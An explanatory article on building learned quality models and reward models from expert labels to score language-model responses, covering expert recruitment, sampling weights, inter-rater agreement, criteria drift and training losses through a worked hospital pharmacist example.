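# Learned quality models: training a model on expert judgements to score language-model responses

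## What a learned quality model is and what it replaces

A learned quality model scores a language model's answers by standards taken from experts. To build one, a team collects answers that qualified people have judged good or bad and fits a model to those judgements. The model then scores new answers that no expert has read. The appeal is mostly economic, because a language model writes far faster than experts can read, and an unqualified reader's judgement is worth little in medicine, law or finance.

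A language model is a system trained on a large amount of text to produce more text, and chat assistants run on such models. A *response* is the text that the model returns to one question or instruction. In an invented example, a hospital runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and the hospital's pharmacists judge whether its answers are acceptable. A nurse asks whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, may take ibuprofen, and the assistant gives a four-sentence response. The hospital wants to know whether that response is acceptable before anyone acts on it.

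### Answers without an answer key

If the hospital's assistant were taking a multiple-choice exam, a program could score it by comparing each chosen letter with the answer key. Open questions have no such key. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) point out that correct answers to one clinical question can differ in wording, order, terminology and level of detail, and that a single answer can mix true and false statements. Their own questions were German medical flashcards, each with one gap to fill and a reference answer, which is about as close to a key as open questions get. The team still needed ten physicians to judge 19,000 model answers, because an answer worded differently from the reference counted as correct if it kept the core medical meaning, which simple string matching cannot determine.

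In other fields, there may not even be a reference answer. Life cycle assessment, for example, adds up a product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal. According to *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), many of its problems have no gold-standard answer, so a response can at best give a clear argument that suits the case.

Whether an answer is correct can also depend on the country. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted an international set of health consultations and its physician-written grading criteria to Japan. Some changes were simple, such as replacing a foreign ambulance number with Japan's 119, while others altered what a good answer had to contain. They then graded the same responses under translated criteria and under the adapted ones, using an automated grader that they had checked against physicians' verdicts.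 On the criteria that had changed, 17.7% of the verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated the same grading.

Traditional automatic metrics such as BLEU, made for translations, and ROUGE, made for summaries, score a text by counting the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) it shares with a reference text. Suppose a pharmacist's reference answer is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin." The response "Take ibuprofen with warfarin" consists entirely of words from the reference, and all three of its two-word runs occur there as well. The response "Avoid that painkiller while you are on a blood thinner" shares no words with the reference, so it scores lower than the dangerous response. The example is extreme, and the effect would be weaker in longer texts, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, also call these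 metrics ineffective for open-ended questions, most of which have no reference answer.

### What expert reading costs

Judgements from people who know the subject are expensive and slow to collect. An oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and some tasks take several hours. In *GDPval*, a test of AI systems on professional work, experts needed over an hour on average for each comparison (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

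*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) itemises the cost of a project in which reviewers scored responses to counselling prompts. Human evaluation took 218 hours and cost $10,528, of which $4,000 went on calibrating experts and training reviewers and $6,528 on the main annotation. The project also made about 46,755 calls to commercial language models, which cost $500.

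Hisada and colleagues limited the work they asked of physicians. For each consultation, a specialist revised the grading criteria, then two other physicians checked the criteria and graded a single response against them. The automated grader did most of the grading, covering three responses from each of 18 models, or 54 per consultation.

Expert grading also has to be repeated, because each verdict applies to one particular response, whereas an exam key can be reused for every candidate who answers the question. Snorkel AI's *LLM fine-tuning and alignment tutorial*, written for customers of the company, which sells data-labelling software, states that each time developers retrain the assistant, it generates new responses and they have to discard the old expert labels. A hospital that retrained its assistant every month would need its pharmacists to grade a new set of responses every month.

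### A model fitted to the experts' verdicts

The name "quality model" comes from Snorkel AI's *Create domain-specific LLM evaluations*. In the method it proposes, experts define what makes a response acceptable, and the software uses their criteria to train a model that predicts whether a given response would be accepted or rejected. *Create domain-specific LLM evaluations* is a vendor's description of its own product and includes no measurements, so it isn't evidence that the method works.

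A *quality model* is any scorer built by fitting parameters, weights or instructions to expert labels. An expert label is a qualified person's recorded judgement of one response, or of which of two responses is better. The model takes a question and a response as input, sometimes with the source documents the response should be based on. For example, one record in Snorkel AI's tutorial contains a question about how moving a credit-card balance affects a credit score, the assistant's answer, and the passages the assistant retrieved. A scorer can check whether the answer follows from those passages only if it receives them.

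The output takes one of three forms. Write *q* for the question, *r* for the response and *d* for any documents:

- a verdict, *f*(*q*, *r*, *d*) = accept or reject;
- a number, *f*(*q*, *r*, *d*) = *s*, where a higher *s* means a better response;
- a preference, *g*(*q*, *r*₁, *r*₂, *d*) = whichever of the two responses is better.

The number *s* is the *score*. A threshold turns it into a verdict, for example by accepting every answer that scores at least 0.7 and rejecting the rest. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of language models used as evaluators, warn that a model may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when comparing them side by side. Preferences can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Fixed scores cannot be circular because numbers are ordered, so a team that wants a ranking has some reason to ask for scores.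 However, scores may miss fine distinctions between similar answers that side-by-side comparison tends to reveal.

A learned quality model doesn't have to be a language model. Snorkel AI has published a small quality model that sorts responses into acceptable and unacceptable using boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many simple yes-or-no splits. Its inputs are measurements of the text, such as how predictable the wording is. Two employees built it in a day. They trained it by weak supervision, using approximate labels generated largely by rules, so it is a borderline case. How far it counts as fitted to expert judgement depends on how much expert judgement went into the rules.

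It is now more common to train an existing language model further on labelled responses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls the result a fine-tuned judge and cautions that a judge trained on people's labels inherits their biases and inconsistencies, which is true of any quality model. If the hospital's pharmacists tend to let vague answers pass, the model will learn to pass them too, because it is trained to match the pharmacists' decisions, whether or not those decisions were right.

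### Prompted judges

A *prompted judge* is a language model that grades responses by following written instructions, without being fitted to expert labels. Zheng and colleagues were the first to study this approach systematically. They showed GPT-4 a question with two answers and asked it to pick the better one or declare a tie. In other versions, they asked it to mark a single answer or gave it a model solution to grade against. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The human judges were a group that the paper calls experts and ordinary users of a public voting site. The questions covered general subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, so the results don't show whether GPT-4 would agree with a specialist, such as a pharmacist judging answers about warfarin.

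The word *judge* on its own covers both quality models and prompted judges. The two are easy to confuse because the same language model can serve as either, and much of the published evidence concerns only prompted judges. For instance, the nine evaluators that Philipp and colleagues tested received the physicians' grading criteria in their instructions but were not trained on the physicians' labels. If a prompted judge does well, a trained one may do better, but that has to be tested. Vendors also distinguish between the two. In Snorkel AI's *How LLM evaluation drives better models in Snorkel Flow* (2024), an imagined health insurer checks its chatbot with three separate tools: a rule that searches for competitors' names, a response quality model and a language-model judge.

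A language-model judge whose prompt has been tuned to match expert labels is a borderline case. Snorkel AI's *Why GenAI evaluation requires SME-in-the-loop for validation and trust* (2025; SME stands for subject-matter expert) describes an engineer who rewrites a judge's prompt until its verdicts match those of the experts on perhaps 10 to 20 conversations, then measures agreement on all 100 that the experts have labelled. The finished judge is a quality model because the experts' labels shaped its prompt, even though the language model's weights did not change. If the engineer had written the same prompt without consulting any labels, the result would be a prompted judge. The distinction matters in practice because the conversations used to tune the prompt can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

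### Older relatives

The idea is much older than chat assistants. Ke and Ng, in a survey of automated essay scoring, trace that field to Ellis Page's Project Essay Grader of 1966, and Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, use Page's paper from that year to frame a review of the following fifty years. The basic method was to measure surface features, such as length, of essays that people had already marked, and to fit a formula that turned those features into marks. Critics later got high marks for deliberate gibberish. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to machine translation, training a metric on human judgements of translations. The metric takes the source sentence, the machine's translation and a human reference, and predicts how people would rate the translation. For English into German, its best version ranked about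 71% of pairs of translations the same way human raters did, compared with 62% for BLEU. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) describes how such metrics have since been trained on lists of errors compiled by professional translators. The reward model is a third example. It gives a response a single number and usually learns from pairs in which somebody preferred one response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained one on hired labellers' comparisons of summaries, though the labellers were not experts. It predicted people's preferences better than ROUGE did, and the team then used its scores to train the model that wrote the summaries.

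### What "without new human labels" means

Once a quality model is trained, nobody has to label each new response. Experts still have to label the responses used to train it, and they have to keep labelling a few afterwards, because the model may stop agreeing with them when the questions or the assistant change. Snorkel AI, a vendor, still expects experts to set the criteria, supply accepted and rejected examples with reasons, explain where the evaluator went wrong, and judge a small sample afresh whenever new conversations from real use come in.

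At the invented hospital, the pharmacists read 1,200 of the assistant's answers and mark 1,080 (90%) acceptable and 120 unacceptable. The team building the quality model trains it on 800 of these answers and uses another 200 to set thresholds, which are the scores an answer must reach for the hospital to accept it without a pharmacist reading it. The team keeps the last 200 as a test set and doesn't use them for training or for setting thresholds, because a model can do well on its training answers merely by memorising them, and a threshold will look better on the answers used to choose it than on any others.

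If each part has the same mix as the whole, the training part contains 720 acceptable answers and 80 unacceptable ones, and each smaller part contains 180 acceptable and 20 unacceptable. The model therefore has 80 examples of what the pharmacists object to, and the hospital can use 20 others to test whether it has learned to recognize such answers.

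## Turning expert judgement into labels

Before training the hospital's quality model, the team decides which experts to ask, which answers to show them, what to have them write down, how many of them read each answer, and what to do when they disagree. What the model learns about bad advice depends on these decisions. Mistakes in them are hard to notice later because the team will test the model against labels from the same process.

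### Who counts as an expert

Researchers use the word "expert" loosely. According to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), most studies of automatic summaries call people experts if they have experience in summarisation or language-processing research, which is knowledge of the task rather than the subject. *LongEval* (2023) surveyed 43 papers on long summaries and found that 17 used experts, often graduate students, while 16 did not specify the kind of annotator.

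Asking people whether they are experts does little to identify accurate labellers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), workers on the crowd platform Prolific judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Those who had said they were experts in English were right 68.5% of the time and the others 69.0%, while local students who piloted the task reached 80.8%. The paper attributes this to the platform's wording, which did not make clear that expertise meant expertise in linguistics.

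A short test with known answers distinguishes candidates better. *LongEval* planted errors in summaries and asked candidates to detect them. Crowd workers with good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose correctly between two options 62% of the time, and freelancers with professional writing experience did so 90% of the time. The hospital could do the same with 20 answers into which a senior pharmacist has introduced errors, such as wrong doses and missed drug interactions.

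Crowd workers can agree with one another and still measure something different from experts. For *SummEval* (2020), a collection of machine-written news summaries, five crowd workers and three experts who had written papers on summarisation scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts before they saw each other's scores. Yet the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reanalysed the scores one criterion at a time and found agreement of at most 0.247 between the groups. One possible explanation, suggested in *SummEval*, is that the crowd workers let a general impression decide all four scores.

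The choice of reader can also change which system looks best. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same Chinese-to-English translations on the same seven-point scale. People wrote two of the ten sets of translations, and machines produced the rest. The professionals ranked the human sets first and second, but the crowd workers ranked them second and seventh. Three professionals and only one crowd worker rated each passage, so individual crowd scores were noisier, but averaging over 2,000 passages should remove most of that noise.

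How far lay readers fall short of experts depends on the criterion. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts agreed closely on how far a response soothed the user (0.80), but the lay readers' average matched the experts' average much less well (0.53). The experts agreed less on how far a response endorsed the user (0.40), and the lay readers' agreement with them was about the same (0.41). If experts share no clear standard for a criterion, paying for their judgement adds little.

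### Which responses to label

A random sample of answers reflects ordinary use, so most of the answers in it are fine. At the hospital, the pharmacists have to read about ten answers to find each additional unacceptable one.

When labels already exist, a team can balance them by dropping examples of the more common kind. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, needed a balanced set of decisions from the European Court of Human Rights. They had 15,221 cases in which the court found a violation and 1,573 in which it found none. They kept all of the rarer kind and drew an equal number of the others, preserving the mix of legal articles and dates. Cases with no violation make up half of the balanced set but about 9% of the full collection, so the balanced set can't be used to estimate how often the court finds no violation.

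The hospital cannot know which answers are unacceptable until a pharmacist has read them, so it needs an easily checked sign that an answer may be unacceptable, such as a nurse's complaint or the name of a high-risk drug. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 unread answers have such a sign and are flagged. If 30% of the flagged answers and 5% of the other 8,000 are unacceptable, there are 1,000 unacceptable answers, or 10% overall. The pharmacists have time to read 400 answers. A random 400 would contain about 40 unacceptable ones, while 200 from each group would contain about 70, with 60 from the flagged group and 10 from the rest.

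The raw share in the second sample is 70/400, or 17.5%, which is far too high. To correct it, the team counts each answer in proportion to the number it stands for. A flagged answer had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it stands for 10 answers, and an unflagged one had a 1 in 40 chance, so it stands for 40. The estimate becomes (60 × 10 + 10 × 40) / 10,000 = 10%, as it should be. In general, if answer *i* had probability *π*ᵢ of entering the sample, and *y*ᵢ is 1 when it is unacceptable and 0 when it is not, then

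estimated share = (1/*N*) × Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sampled answers and *N* is the number of answers in the whole pool. Survey statisticians know this as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Oversampling flagged answers more heavily can make the estimate less precise. If the pharmacists read 360 flagged answers and 40 unflagged ones, they would find about 110 unacceptable answers, but the 40 unflagged ones would have to represent 8,000 answers. The standard error of the estimated share, which is the typical sampling error, would be about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the random sample and 1.4 for the even split. If they read only flagged answers, no weighting could account for the 400 bad answers that the screen missed. Every answer therefore needs some chance of selection, and the team has to store that chance with the label. The team needs the same weights when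 it measures a quality model on such a sample, since the errors a screen catches may be easier to recognise than those it misses.

### What form the label takes

| Form of label | What the pharmacist does | Cost | What the label keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Reads one answer and gives a verdict | Lowest | Whether the answer meets the standard, but not why or by how much |
| Rating scale | Reads one answer and scores it, say from 1 to 5 | Low | Degrees of quality, blurred by each person's use of the scale |
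| Preference | Reads two answers and picks the better | Two readings for one verdict | Fine differences, but not whether either answer is acceptable |
| Marked errors or rubric items | Marks each fault and its severity, or checks each criterion | Usually highest | Where and why the answer fails |

Experts may use the same rating scale differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, the average score ranged from 2.30 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. Individual rankings were closer to the group's when raters compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave ratings (0.71 to 0.87).

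Preferences avoid the problem of scale, but a comparison of two dangerous answers still marks one as better. Preferences can also change when people repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten ordinary participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called one response "much better", and in 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" pairs, which have more consistent labels but make the test easier.

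Marking individual errors preserves the most information about an expert's judgement, because researchers can turn the marks into an overall verdict but not the reverse. Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to mark up to five errors in each passage and give each error a category and a severity. The passage's score is the sum of its penalties: 5 for most major errors, 1 for most minor ones, 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, and 25 for a passage too garbled to assess. A passage with one major and two minor errors scores 7, where 0 is perfect. Researchers can change these weights later without asking the translators to mark the passages again.

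Detailed labels are expensive. *UniSumEval* (2024) spent more than $30,000 on them for 2,025 summaries, about $15 each, even with crowd workers. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reduced the cost by asking for marked passages, severities and an overall score, but no error categories. On English-to-German translations, this matched the quality of the full scheme, took less time and didn't require specialists in error marking. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), an expert revises an existing set of marks, which adds to the cost but improves their quality. When the first marks came from an automatic system, revising them took 12% less time than starting afresh for Chinese to English, but only 2% less for English to German.

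Asking annotators to mark passages may add little time if they are already reading closely. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators, whose expertise the paper does not specify, took 419 seconds to compare two long responses. They took 455 seconds, 9% longer, when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. The annotators rarely marked the same passages, partly because they did not have to mark every fault. An unmarked sentence is therefore not necessarily one the annotator approved of. A rubric removes that doubt by requiring a yes or no on every item.

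The best trade-off for the hospital is probably to have the pharmacists give a verdict on every answer, and mark a passage and write a reason only when they reject one. They would then write reasons for only about one answer in ten.

### How far experts agree

Suppose two of the pharmacists read the same 100 answers. Each accepts 90, and they give the same verdict on 92. But two people who accepted 90% of answers at random, without reading them, would also agree most of the time. They would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two pharmacists fill. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

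κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both pharmacists accept 86 answers, both reject 6, and they split on 8, so they agree on only 6 of the 14 answers that at least one of them rejects. Haldar and Hockenmaier give a more extreme case. If two raters each use one label 95% of the time, chance agreement is 90.5%, so raters who agree on 90% of items agree less often than they would by chance.

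Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If each pharmacist accepted half the answers and they still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.84, so kappas from an oversampled batch and a random batch are not comparable. Weighted kappa treats near misses on a rating scale as partial agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters and missing labels. A correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, so a harsh rater and a lenient one can correlate perfectly.

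Experts often agree less than an outsider might expect. In GDPval, they agreed on 71% of comparisons. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 practising managers to rate a language model's advice on ten business decisions. The average rank correlation between two managers was 0.158. That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the average rating was 4.58 out of 5, and when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, the ranking depends on trivial differences in how each manager scores.

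Some of the disagreement comes from the criteria. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts judge 200 supportive conversations on 21 criteria. The median weighted kappa was 0.58, but the experts agreed much more on visible behaviour than on inner states. Kappa was 0.77 for whether a response gave practical advice and 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Haldar and Hockenmaier's reanalysis of *SummEval* shows the same pattern, with expert agreement of 0.80 on factual consistency and 0.40 on relevance.

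How much experts agree also depends on the cases they judge. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether responses to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and passed 77% of responses, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%. If every case had two readers, kappa would be about 0.36. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The paper treats the remaining 81.8% largely as noise in judgement, but its statistical model has no separate term for response quality, so this share must also include differences in quality between responses.

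Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Two pharmacists who don't know a patient's kidney function, for example, have to guess at it and may guess differently. Supplying such details when collecting labels should help somewhat, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

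How many experts should read each answer depends on how closely they agree. If the average correlation between two raters is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which is the correlation to expect with the average of another *k* raters like them. For the managers, this gives 0.27 with two raters and 0.75 with all sixteen. Two experts whose scores correlated at 0.6 would do as well as the sixteen managers.

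The same arithmetic makes a judge look better when researchers compare it with an average. Ozturk Birim and colleagues' prompted judge correlated at 0.715 with the managers' average, and they compared this with the correlation of 0.158 between individual managers. A fairer benchmark is the correlation between one manager and the average of the other fifteen, which should be about 0.34. The judge's correlation is still higher, but by a smaller margin. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) made the fairer comparison with ordinary participants. Its prompted judge tracked the group's average better than 29 of 36 individuals did, but only about as well as the average of two people picked at random.

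The hospital may not be able to identify contentious answers in advance and reserve second readings for them. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from the text and did little better than chance. A workable compromise is to have two pharmacists read a random portion of the answers, to measure agreement, and every answer in the test set, where a wrong label does the most harm.

### Settling disagreements

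Many teams ask experts to discuss their disagreements. For *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three master's students with experience in summarising opinions discussed every rating on which they differed by two points or more, until they were within one point of each other. The *SummEval* experts reviewed their large disagreements while able to see each other's scores, and their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise came from correcting obvious mistakes, but some may have come from deference, as the *SummEval* team acknowledged, so 0.71 does not show how well three experts would agree if they worked alone. Teams that hold discussions should keep the original labels and report agreement on those.

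Averaging and majority votes take less effort, and both work well when experts differ through carelessness, because independent slips tend to cancel out. If one pharmacist is simply harsher than another, subtracting each person's average score removes most of the difference. But neither averaging nor voting suits a real difference of opinion. Suppose one pharmacist thinks every answer about warfarin should tell the nurse to call the prescriber, and another thinks this wastes time. If they rate an answer 1 and 5, the average is 3, which reflects neither view and is the same score as for an answer both found mediocre. If a third pharmacist is added and the majority decides, the losing view is dropped from the data, and the model learns that the answer was clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable.

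The alternative is to store each label with the name of the person who gave it and to model the raters separately. The quality model then predicts the label each pharmacist would give, as the LLM-Rubric method does, and the hospital can see where they are likely to disagree. This takes many labels per person, and some people's labels are hard to predict. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, fine-tuned a small language model separately on the scores that each of nine experts had given to business proposals. It matched the expert's exact score between 22% and 46% of the time, depending on the expert. Modelling the raters also doesn't settle the policy question, so someone at the hospital still has to decide whether answers about warfarin must mention the prescriber.

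### Why criteria change while people grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often work out their criteria by grading outputs, whereas all of the above assumes that experts know what they are looking for when they start. The researchers watched nine software practitioners use a tool that turned grading criteria into automatic checks, on a task that involved picking out names from tweets. The practitioners added criteria when they met a kind of error they had not imagined, and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model produced. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*.

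A short session with nine developers is weak evidence about pharmacists, who start with professional guidance and years of practice, but later work is consistent with the finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds a scoring tool on the premise that people discover criteria by working through outputs. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who had a long list of criteria merged many of them into a few overall impressions, and their judgements shifted between rounds.

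Raters can also change their verdicts while keeping the same criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included one identical idea in both. The two scores for that idea agreed only moderately (0.59, where 1 is perfect). Yet the weight researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable, and the average score rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. This looks more like individual inconsistency than a new standard. The team also fitted a quality model to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. Ratings appeared to improve, but the improvement disappeared once the team allowed for the changed scores on the repeated idea.

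The practical response is to label a pilot batch, rewrite the criteria, and label again. In a study by Namazov and colleagues, legal experts labelled three court decisions independently, met to resolve their disagreements and revised their guidelines, then repeated the process with batches of four, two and three more. Among other changes, they defined more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion. CH-Wang and colleagues used their pilot to create the labels. Three annotators explained in their own words what they liked and disliked in 100 responses, and the researchers sorted the explanations into 39 checkboxes for the main study. The vendor Snorkel AI reports in *Scaling trust* (2025) that agreement between automated judges and human reviewers rose by 30–50% in some projects after it refined the rubric, but it does not describe those projects.

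Rewriting has limits. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scoring conversations for conflict resolution and project management reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration. Experts may also be unable to state the rules they use. When Lin and colleagues added each expert's written criteria to the background information they gave a model, it predicted the scores of seven of the nine experts less accurately. The experts wrote the criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalisations.

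At the hospital, two pharmacists might each label the same 50 answers, including some that the screen flagged, and write a reason for every rejection. They then discuss the answers they labelled differently. Some disagreements will be slips, others will come from missing details about the patient, and a few will reveal an unwritten rule, such as one on whether a correct answer that omits a warning is acceptable. After rewriting the criteria, they relabel all 50, because a new rule can also change verdicts they had agreed on. They should relabel without seeing their old verdicts, because one participant in Shankar and colleagues' study admitted to failing outputs just to stay consistent with earlier grades. They should measure agreement on a fresh batch, since they have already discussed answers from the first.

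## Training a classifier or reward model on the labels

The hospital has 800 training answers, only 80 of them unacceptable. These are far too few to teach a model English or pharmacology, so the team adapts an existing language model to produce a score.

### From text to one number

The model receives the question and the answer as one string, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a representation, and revises the list layer by layer in light of the surrounding text. In the models behind most chat assistants, a token's representation depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's representation covers the whole string. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, in which a small output layer turns this final representation, *h*, into a score:

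*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*.

The layer multiplies each number in *h* by a weight from *w*, sums the results and adds a constant *b* to get a score. The weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. Training repeatedly scores some labelled answers, computes a *loss* that increases as the scores fit the experts' labels less well, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The team can train the output layer alone or together with the rest of the language model. Training only the output layer reduces the scorer's capacity to memorise the 800 answers, but limits it to distinctions the language model already represents. Long training also makes memorising more likely, and according to the textbook, developers usually train a reward model on only one pass through the data.

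### Accept-or-reject labels

The logistic function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), converts any score into a number *p* between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that an expert would accept the answer. The usual loss for such labels is *cross-entropy*:

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where *y* is 1 if the expert accepted the answer and 0 if not. An answer that scores 1.2 has *p* = 0.77. If the pharmacist accepted it, the loss is 0.26, and if the pharmacist rejected it, 1.46. The pressure on the score is proportional to *p* − *y*, so the rejection pushes it down more than three times as hard as the acceptance would push it up (0.77 against 0.23).

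When 90% of the labels are "acceptable", a scorer can reach a low loss by giving every answer a 0.9 probability of being acceptable, regardless of its content. It is then right nine times out of ten but never rejects an answer. A common remedy is to count each unacceptable answer nine times in the loss, which gives both kinds equal total weight but adds no new examples of unacceptable answers. The scorer is then trained as if half of all answers were unacceptable, so its output *p* understates the probability of acceptance. To correct this, the team multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 9. An output of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 9, so the real probability of acceptance is 0.9.

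### Preferences

When experts compare two answers, the model scores each one separately and the loss depends only on the gap between the scores. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, the probability that an expert prefers A to B is

*P*(A over B) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the expert's choice. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives A a 0.69 probability of being preferred. If the pharmacist preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the pharmacist preferred B, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training narrows the gap.

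Training on preference pairs uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same probability and loss as −3.8 and −4.6. Nothing in the training fixes where zero lies, so no score marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Because the two answers in a pair normally respond to the same question, a model could also add 5 to the score of every answer about warfarin and nothing to those about paracetamol without changing its loss. A threshold that worked for one question might therefore fail for the next. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) put the raw scores of a leading reward model, trained on 26 million preference pairs, through the logistic function and treated the results as probabilities that an answer was correct. This gave a probability of 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47.

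The Bradley–Terry formula also does not allow for ties. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions letting raters mark a tie as a third outcome. A simpler treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, instead made annotators choose, to stop them from staying neutral. Three to five annotators from a labelling company marked each pair on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". The team averaged the three most similar marks, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those differed widely, and then dropped the 22% that averaged close to zero. Agreement (weighted kappa) rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise comes from the filtering itself, since discarding the annotator who disagrees is bound to raise agreement. The filtering also removes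 close calls from the data used to train the model.

A preference label can record how much better one response is, as well as which one is better. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using this strength, with *m* equal to 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". The margin version subtracts *m* from the gap before applying the logistic function, which trains the model to produce a gap of at least about that size. The scaled version multiplies the ordinary loss by *m*. For the gap of 0.8 above and a "much better" label, the margin loss is 2.31 and the scaled loss is 1.11.

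### Ratings and separate qualities

The simplest way to use ratings is to train the score to match them, with the squared difference as the loss. This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which experts may not intend. *Ordinal regression* assumes only that the ratings are in order. It learns cut points between adjacent ratings and applies the logistic function σ to the score minus each cut point. Suppose the ratings are "unacceptable", "borderline" and "acceptable", with cut points at −1 and 1. An answer scoring 1.2 has a probability of σ(2.2) = 0.90 of being better than unacceptable and σ(0.2) = 0.55 of being acceptable, which leaves 0.35 for borderline and 0.10 for unacceptable. The cut points also give the scores a fixed reference, which preferences lack. *WildReward* (2026) uses ordinal regression to train reward models on ordinary users' conversations.

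Wang and colleagues could compare the methods fairly because the same annotators had both rated and compared the same responses. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and tested each model on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
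| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences with margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then scaled preferences | 93.7 |

The RewardBench scores in the table span about two points, so the choice between ratings and preferences seems to matter little when the labels are made with equal care. However, RewardBench tests only how well a model ranks responses. A hospital that has to decide whether a single answer is acceptable has a strong reason to collect verdicts or ratings, regardless of where they rank in the table.

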